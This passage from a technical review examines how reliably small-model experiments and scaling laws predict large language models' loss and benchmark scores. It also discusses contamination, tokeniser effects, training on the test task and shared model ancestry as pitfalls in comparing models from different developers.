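These details distort the results of small models much more than those of large ones. This changes the slope of the fitted line, so the error grows with extrapolation. The error can also fail to show up in the losses. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the original setup made small models perform worse than necessary but also undercounted their compute. These two errors nearly cancelled, so correcting them barely changed the curve of best loss against compute. A group could therefore forecast the loss well and still choose the wrong model size.

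Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently reached a similar explanation. They simulated Hoffmann and colleagues' study at a small scale, leaving out the embedding parameters (the vectors that represent each token) as Kaplan and colleagues had done. They obtained an exponent close to 0.73, the figure Kaplan and colleagues reached after adjusting for batch size. The unadjusted exponent was 0.88, and Porian and colleagues argue that the overlong warm-up is also needed to explain it.

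Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis also had a flaw. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways, one of which was fitting the formula with separate terms. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which partly reconstructs their data, finds that the uncertainty they reported for this fit was implausibly small. A corrected fit agrees with their other two methods, so the correction does not change the advice to scale parameters and data equally.

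### Tuning small models thoroughly

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that bad tuning usually explains such episodes, from which many researchers have concluded that very small models are unreliable guides. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many random combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size, and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not recover a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

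Good hyperparameter settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations at each size therefore has a 72% chance of missing that range with the smaller model and a 27% chance with the larger one. The small models' losses will tend to be too high, which makes the curve of loss against model size look steeper than it is.

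Lourie and colleagues also found that how they counted parameters made little difference to their forecasts of the loss. This does not necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, who were estimating how to divide compute, because a method can be right about one of these and wrong about the other, as the cancelling errors above show.

Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the floor varied widely. This affected a practical decision about where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the signals passing through the network at a steady scale. Placing them after each block would eventually perform better if each design had its own floor, but placing them before each block would stay ahead if both designs shared one. Lourie and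 colleagues preferred placing them before each block, partly because that design was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they tested. The field had already settled on the same design, but for a new question nobody would know which assumption about the floor gives the right answer.

### Transferring hyperparameters with μP

Researchers can search hyperparameters exhaustively for a model with 4 million parameters but not for one with 70 billion, so they need a rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones. Without one, an apparent effect of size may come from one model being better tuned than the other. The best-known rule is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021.

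A learning rate that suits a small network can be too high for a wider one. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so many of the terms cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the layer's width. Training moves the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the effects of these changes add up and grow in proportion to the width. With Adam, a common optimiser that moves all weights by roughly similar amounts, a learning rate that works at a width of 256 would change the outputs 16 times as much at a width of 4,096.

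*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the remedy for hidden layers, which is to make the learning rate inversely proportional to the width, so a rate of 0.008 at a width of 256 becomes 0.0005 at 4,096. μP also adjusts the initial weights and adds a multiplier to each layer. With these changes, the best base learning rate should stay about the same as the network gets wider. *σTransfer* (2026) describes the main demonstration, from *Tensor Programs V* (2022), in which settings found with a 40-million-parameter model worked for one with 6.7 billion. The search used about 7% as much compute as one pretraining run of the large model.

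The theory behind μP is about infinitely wide networks, and *μpscaling small models* (2026) notes that transfer has been formally proved only in simple settings. In practice, the small network often has to be more than 100 units wide. Larger runs also differ from small ones in more than width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes reliable transfer as an open problem for mixture-of-experts models with more than about 128 small experts, a design that many large models now use.

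It is also unclear which part of μP makes hyperparameters transfer across model sizes. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that changing only the embedding layer's learning rate made them transfer almost as well under the standard parametrisation. For a comparison across sizes, this matters less than whether the chosen rule keeps every model close to its best settings. Researchers can check that by trying a few nearby learning rates at the largest size their compute budget allows.

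### Forecasts published before the run

A formula may fit existing results partly because its designers made choices after seeing them, so a better test is to publish a forecast before training the large model. The Marin project did this with its Delphi suite. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of those models, the forecast for the largest run was within 0.2% of its final loss. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. It took 10²³ operations, about 300 times the compute used to make the forecast.

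Delphi's training recipe included a transfer rule in the style of μP, with a correction for longer training. The correction multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For 600 billion tokens, this factor is about 0.19, so keeping the rate found in short runs would have meant training the large model at about five times the prescribed rate.

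Delphi's success can be consistent with the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, even though one of their four datasets comes from Held and colleagues and is apparently Delphi's own. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured disagreement in compute, and near the floor a large difference in compute produces only a small difference in loss. In the example with a floor of 1.7, a model with 1 trillion parameters has a loss of 1.734, and one with about 470 billion has a loss of 1.744. A forecast of the loss could be wrong by only 0.6% and still imply a model half or twice the right size. Percentage errors also look small when most of the loss is a floor that no model can get below.

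*Predict before you train* (2026) fits a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and predicts the losses of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. This forecast was higher than the model's final loss.

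These results are strong evidence that developers can forecast the loss of their own large runs from small ones if they keep the recipe and data fixed. However, they cover a limited range. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used about 25 times the compute of the largest Delphi model. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that a change in the data or the optimisation can change the curve itself.

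### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often want to know which of two datasets will produce the better large model, which requires predicting only the models' ranking. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small models predict this ranking correctly. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. Below the largest size, they stopped runs with the second and third seeds early to save compute.

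DataDecide compared all 300 pairs of its collections of training data by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The winner of each pair was the collection whose 1-billion-parameter models scored higher on average across three seeds. Comparing models with 150 million parameters predicted the winner about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training one of these smaller models takes only about 2% as much compute as training one with 1 billion parameters.

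Some of those errors are unavoidable with this method. If one collection is better for small models and another for large ones, a comparison at a single small size will always pick the wrong one. Fitting a scaling law to several sizes could in principle detect such a crossover, but none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions than single-size comparison for the same compute. They often saw the curves cross but could not easily tell real crossovers from noise, since the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as much as 2 percentage points for some collections.

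The choice of measurement greatly affected how well small models predicted the results of large ones. Small models answer many benchmark questions at chance level, so their accuracy reveals little about the data. Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This let them predict more than 80% of the decisions on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two tests of programming, with 0.01% of the large model's compute. It did not help with two mathematics benchmarks, where predictions of accuracy stayed close to chance. Close to the target size, accuracy was usually the better measure.

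DataDecide tests extrapolation only up to 1 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 team chose its data by extrapolating to models a thousand times larger, and Patel and Han's doubts about whether findings on data carry over to larger models apply there too. The 80% success rate between 150 million and 1 billion parameters therefore probably overestimates the success rate for extrapolations that large.

### From loss to benchmark scores

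Loss is easier to forecast than performance on a particular task. Researchers usually predict the loss from compute, then predict the task score from the loss. The second step relies on the relation between loss and score continuing beyond the models already tested.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Some of this irregularity may come from noisy tests or from strict metrics that make gradual progress look like a jump, so the underlying abilities may be predictable on more than 39% of the tasks. Even so, a researcher should show that a task scales smoothly before extrapolating its score.

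Even a smooth trend may depend on details of the experiment. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on some common text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. With the same models and test scores, they found that the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they measured it on computer code.

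They also examined ten tasks that the earlier study and DataDecide shared, and showed three for which the trends looked different. On a test of common sense, the earlier study's scores rose and fell, while the DataDecide models' scores followed a clean curve. The earlier study had offered fewer answer choices, and its models had a different architecture. On a reading test, the DataDecide models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

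Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic in their 2026 study. They cite evidence that models trained on the same data have nearly the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If so, someone comparing architectures can choose the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without forecasting any benchmark. This method does not work for comparing datasets, because changing the data changes the relation between loss and ability.

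Marin used the two-step approach to forecast Delphi's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Below about 10²¹ operations, the models scored near chance, but the probabilities they assigned to correct answers improved smoothly. The team therefore extrapolated the probabilities and used results from other models to convert them into scores. This method can forecast scores before they start to rise, but it assumes that the conversion is the same for Delphi as for the other models.

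### Seeds that succeed or fail

All these methods assume that training runs at a given model size produce similar results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can be false for some skills. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers, and others had not.

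As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could easily mistake the gradual rise for a threshold. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. With one run at each size, the researcher will see a failure followed by a success 49% of the time, which looks like a sudden new ability. They will see a success followed by a failure 9% of the time, which looks as if scale hurt performance. The other 42% of the time, nothing will seem to change.

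The clusters remained visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced the share of fully correct answers with a continuous measure based on the loss, so strict scoring alone does not explain them. The result therefore differs from jumps that disappear under a smoother metric.

As a substitute for repeatedly pretraining larger models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most seeds of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the seeds split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every seed scored about 25% or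 higher. The larger model already did so consistently at 10%.

The training loss of these models varied smoothly around a single peak, while their loss on MMLU questions formed separate clusters. This suggests that near the point where a skill becomes learnable, two runs with almost the same loss can differ in whether they have the skill. Models trained on the same data may still have the same abilities at the same loss on average, but not in every case. However, the experiment mainly concerns relearning an answer format after damage to two layers, so it is weak evidence about how often full pretraining runs split in this way.

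Results can vary more between random seeds in larger models than in smaller ones. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. The example questions fitted two rules, one based on the sentence's grammatical structure and the other on word order alone. With three layers, most seeds applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two. With six layers, most learned the grammatical rule and scored 100%, but some learned the word-order rule and scored zero. Someone extrapolating from the three-layer models would have expected moderate improvement and would not have predicted the scores of zero.

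## Comparing models from different developers

Forecasts from small models work best when the training recipe and data stay fixed, but models from different developers rarely share either. The table lists the main differences and a false conclusion about generalisation that each can lead to.

| Difference | Example | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One model has trained on the test questions | It can solve new problems of that kind |
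| Tokeniser | One model uses longer tokens, so its loss per token is higher | It predicts text less well |
| Architecture | The newer architecture comes with newer data | The architecture generalises better |
| Compute | One model had ten times as much training compute | Its recipe generalises better |
| Post-training | One model has practised multiple-choice questions | It knows more |
| Test prompts | A length limit cuts off one model's working | It reasons less well |
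| Disclosure | One developer reports overlap with the test and the other reports nothing | The second model had no overlap |

Researchers can remove some of these differences by running every model with the same prompts and settings, and by comparing models at equal compute if the developers publish parameter and token counts. The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. Patel and Han separated it from the effect of data by training a model for every combination of architecture and dataset, which nobody can do with finished models from several companies.

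Missing information limits all such corrections. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and outsiders can't measure the overlap without the training data. Even documented models can cause confusion, as apparently happened with the training data of two ResNet series.

### Converting loss to bits per byte

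To compare models with different tokenisers, researchers can convert their losses per token to bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}\times\frac{L}{\ln 2},$$

where L is the loss in nats per token. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.2 nats and its tokens average 5 bytes. Then

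$$A:\ \frac{2.0}{4\times 0.693}=0.72, \qquad B:\ \frac{2.2}{5\times 0.693}=0.63.$$

Model A has the lower perplexity, 7.4 against 9.0, but model B compresses the text better. Model B's predictions could be used to store a megabyte of the text in about 79 kilobytes, compared with 90 for model A. The comparison is valid only if both losses are measured on the same text. The bytes per token must also be measured on that text, because the same tokeniser produces tokens of different average length on English, Hindi and computer code.

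*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokeniser, although researchers often describe it as independent. The paper's test is that models that have learned nothing should score the same. An untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability needs log₂V bits per token, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose model A has 32,768 tokens and model B has 131,072. Model A needs 15 bits per token, or 3.75 bits per byte at 4 bytes per token. Model B needs 17 bits per token, but at 5 bytes per token this is 3.40 bits per byte, so it is ahead by 0.35 bits per byte before any training.

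Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored best on English web text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two published tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

The conversion still measures compression correctly, and model B in the example does compress the text better. But some of its lead may come from the tokeniser rather than from anything the network learned. Subtracting the untrained score would not show how much, because training changes the predictions that score depends on. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can meet three reasonable conditions at once: only the true distribution of text gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte meets the first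 two but not the third.

Another flaw is that the usual calculation counts only the probability of the standard way to split a text into tokens, even when other splits are valid. For example, a model might write "unhappy" as one token or as "un" followed by "happy". *Paloma* (2023) points out that this puts a model at a disadvantage if it gives some probability to the other valid splits. According to the same paper, the most rigorous solution is to use one vocabulary in every experiment. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) goes further and treats scores per word or per character as comparable only between models with the same tokeniser. Neither rule helps someone compare finished models from two companies.

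A lower score in bits per byte also does not necessarily mean better performance on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed versions of a 24-layer network that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. Across these versions, they correlated bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with scores on those benchmarks. The correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas a strong link would have produced values near −1. Noise partly explains the weak correlations, since the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenisers as they would between repeated runs.

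The number of bits a model needs for a correct multiple-choice answer includes the bits for giving one of the listed options at all and the bits for picking the right one. Accuracy depends only on the second part. In 49 published models, changing the tokeniser mostly affected the first. Differences in bits per byte between developers, including any derived from the loss figures of OpenAI and Anthropic, are therefore weak evidence about which model will do better on a given task.

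### Contamination and fresh tests

Contamination means that test questions, or text very close to them, were in a model's training data. It is common in public web text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of MMLU's entries and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, were contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a large text collection. The ARC-Challenge share was many times higher than in the Pile, the older collection used to train the Pythia models. Models trained on the two collections would therefore have had very different exposure to ARC-Challenge, although exposure alone does not prove that a model memorised anything.

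One way to detect the effect is to write a new version of the test, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, known as GSM1k, without help from any language model, and did not publish them.

A fall in scores is only informative if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues matched the new problems to the old ones by the estimated number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models older than GSM8K, and so unable to have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

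The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the original test. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With 1,205 problems, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance. A consistent drop across a family is better evidence of a real difference. Models that gave the original test questions a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that some models had partly memorised those questions.

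A contaminated model could still have the skill being tested. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. A model that shows no drop may also have had contaminated training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had filtered the data for that model alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

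Zhang, Da and colleagues raised the maximum answer length from the standard 256 tokens to 1,000, because the lower limit stopped some models before they had finished their working. Keeping that limit would have made a model that wrote longer solutions look worse at mathematics.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence, for four recent base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer, and ignored any question that was in the prompt. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit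 for leaked questions.

| Model | Leaked from HumanEval (programming) | Leaked from GSM8K | Average score | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The original ranking is clearly unreliable, but the new one does not rank the models by ability either, because it gives no credit for leaked questions, even those a model could have solved without memorising them. ERNIE's score on GSM8K drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions remain eligible for credit, so it answered about 86% of those correctly. That could be real skill, or ERNIE may have memorised some of these questions too without reproducing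 them in this test. Only a new test of equal difficulty could distinguish between these explanations.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tests two models as coding agents on modified versions of 89 existing tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks are harder. Task difficulty is a less likely explanation for a second result. On 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules while solving the task that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier model, Kimi-K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the exact counts are uncertain.

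Newly published text can also replace test questions altogether. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares base models by how well they compress such text. This avoids old test sets, but the paper notes that recent publication does not guarantee a clean test. For example, a new web page may quote an old one at length.

### Training on the test task

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark without training on any of its questions. Developers may add question-and-answer data to pretraining, rewrite documents as exercises, or choose a data mixture because it improves benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading because developers do it to different degrees.

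They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare older and newer models at equal compute, they fitted

$$A = a\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r,$$

where A is accuracy, C the pretraining compute and r the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy begins to rise above chance when log C reaches c. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of being new. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

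Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant.

Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with maximum moves of 21 and 16. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at any given level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing on either test. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends, which suggests that Pythia's apparent failure to improve with scale was largely due to a lack of preparation for the tests.

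Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. This produced a gap much like the one between old and new models, and fine-tuning both groups removed it.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose, as MMLU does. When the researchers switched MMLU to the cloze format, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so contamination probably does not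 explain the gap. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

The case is less clear for GSM8K. The fine-tuning data contained about 200 million tokens of worked mathematics, enough to teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. Even if newer models had learned more mathematics during pretraining, fine-tuning could have let the older ones catch up. Equal scores after fine-tuning show that a small amount of training was enough to close the gap, but the gap may still have reflected a real difference in mathematical ability. A user who does not plan to fine-tune would still benefit from the newer models' advantage.

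The adjustment also affects claims about emergence. Without it, models started to do better than chance on MMLU at about 10²² training operations, roughly the compute used to train Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After every model was trained on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, close to the compute used for the 410-million-parameter model. Switching to a smooth metric had not removed the jump in performance. Some of the apparent thresholds in comparisons across developers may therefore reflect how much training each model has had on similar examples.

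In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark before testing it. Normally, even benchmarks of similar skills can rank models differently. Across 24 benchmarks and 61 models, they found that the rankings became much more consistent after fine-tuning. This method measures a model's potential rather than its performance when a user first downloads it.

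*Mordal* (2025) reports that four combinations of vision and language models still differed by up to 10 or 11 percentage points after identical training on the task. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning erases every real difference between models.

The method requires suitable training data and access to the weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training data by using reinforcement learning on the test questions, and reports a similar improvement in the agreement between rankings. *Leaderboard Incentives* gives a theoretical argument for the adjustment by treating benchmarking as a game between developers. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy). If every model receives the same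 tuning before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

### Models with shared ancestry

Statistical tests usually assume that each model is an independent observation, but many published models aren't independent because developers fine-tune one another's models, average the weights of several, or train a model on another model's outputs (distillation). *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 public models from the family of a single checkpoint, Qwen 2.5-7B, so a study that treated them as independent would count one pretraining run 143 times.

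A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If n models come in families of m, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information about an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For 20 models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.8, the result is 4.8. A study that treated all 20 as independent would understate its standard error by about half. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed for this by grouping models by family when they calculated statistical significance.

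In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% expected from random choice.

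Shared developers and base architectures explained part of this. On the larger leaderboard, after controlling for accuracy and other characteristics, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. Some links between models are not public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

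More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. These models may have trained on much of the same text. They may also fail mostly on questions with a very plausible wrong option or a faulty answer key. Similar mistakes alone therefore do not prove that two models share an ancestor.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the errors of 38 models while accounting for wrong options that attract many models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer to a question anyway. The 703 possible pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 37 of them, so they estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of models instead of pairs. On all ten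 benchmarks, models whose free-form answers had more similar patterns of text tended to share more wrong answers, but the association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.216 between dissimilarity and shared errors.

*TokenPrint* (2026) measures the similarity between pairs of models whose relationships are known, correcting for the overlap between their vocabularies. The average score was 0.332 for a base model and its fine-tuned version (from only three pairs), 0.276 for models from the same lineage, 0.248 for successive generations and 0.166 for unrelated models. Models trained on identical data scored 0.349, so sharing training data can make two models as similar as a base model and its fine-tuned version.

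Distillation is harder to trace, because the student may have a different architecture and its developer may not mention the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes the practice as widely adopted. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found high degrees of distillation in most of the models it tested, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. It tested for similar responses and for models that misidentified themselves. Both can also arise when a developer trains on web pages that contain another model's output, which *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes is difficult to prevent. The models are not statistically independent, whether they were distilled or trained on such pages.

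### Scaling laws from published models

Differences between developers' models can also help researchers fit scaling laws. One developer usually publishes only three to five sizes of a model, too few for a reliable fit, but together developers have published hundreds of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined data from different model families by assuming that all models draw on the same few capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

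"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and was close to a general average. The second mainly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three captured about 97%. This is a strong result, since the first three components would capture at least 37.5% for any eight benchmarks, but it depends on the choice of benchmarks and partly reflects the wide range of model sizes.

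Let S be a model's scores on the three components. For a model m in family f, trained with compute C, the two main assumptions are

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{Y_m}{1-Y_m} \approx \beta^{T}S_m + k.$$

The first equation has separate values of θ and ν for each family, which represent that family's efficiency. The second predicts the success rate Y on a harder task. Its parameters β and k are the same for every family, so researchers can pool the models. Within families, the first component closely followed the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

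Ruan and colleagues expressed the results as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. If a model trained with 2.5 × 10²² operations performs as well as a Llama 2 model would with 10²³, its family is four times as compute-efficient at that level of performance.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used it to predict the results of 30 larger models. On four tasks previously described as emergent, the predictions were much more accurate than those based directly on compute or model size. Many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so for these they made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and leaving GSM8K out of the eight benchmarks. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that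 September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models.

These predictions require the larger model's own scores on simple benchmarks. Predicting GPT-4's results as an agent required its scores on tests such as MMLU, so the prediction could not have been made before GPT-4 was trained. Forecasting an untrained model also requires the first equation, with enough published models from the same family to estimate θ and ν, and it assumes that the developer keeps the same training recipe.

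The method also assumes that benchmark scores mean the same thing in every family, but contamination and training on the test task both undermine this assumption. Judged by its unadjusted scores, ERNIE would seem the most capable of the four base models above, and a formula based on those scores might overestimate its performance on an unfamiliar task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task may even be the main reason some families look more efficient. If so, the equations could still predict scores on similar tests, but a family that looks efficient would not necessarily have a better architecture or learning method.

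Common ancestry among models can also make skills appear correlated. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* also reduces benchmark scores to a few factors, but it controls for the base model as a confounder. Pooling scores from different model families also risks Simpson's paradox. The number of factors may depend on how the models are prepared before testing. When all models received the same fine-tuning before each test, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that a single factor accounted for almost all the variation in scores.

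In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) asked how much of a scaling law for loss carries over from one model family to another. They collected results for 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, using the formula with separate terms for model size and data. The fitted parameters often differed greatly between families.

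They then took the scaling law's two parameters for the effect of model size from earlier published work, and estimated the other three from the checkpoints of one smaller model in the new family. For OLMo, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. For Meta's OPT, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were wrong by 37%, 25% and 15% when based on models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. The two published parameters also failed for T5-Pile, which has a different type of architecture.

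Tokenisers may cause some of these errors. Converting a family's losses to bits per byte multiplies every term of the formula by the same number, which changes the coefficient of the model term but not the exponents. Borrowing that coefficient from a family with a different tokeniser therefore introduces an error, even if both families improve with size at the same rate.

Choshen and colleagues consider an error of about 4% the best one can usually expect, partly because published losses vary by up to 3.5% between seeds. They note that the changes developers test typically alter the loss by 4% to 50%, so a forecast with a larger error can still help with decisions about the changes that have larger effects. But an error of 4% is large when comparing two good models. In the earlier example of a scaling law with a floor of 1.7, a model with 1 billion parameters would have to be about 2.2 times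 as large to reduce its loss by 4%. Marin's Delphi forecast, made within a single recipe, was far more accurate.

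## The pretraining loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

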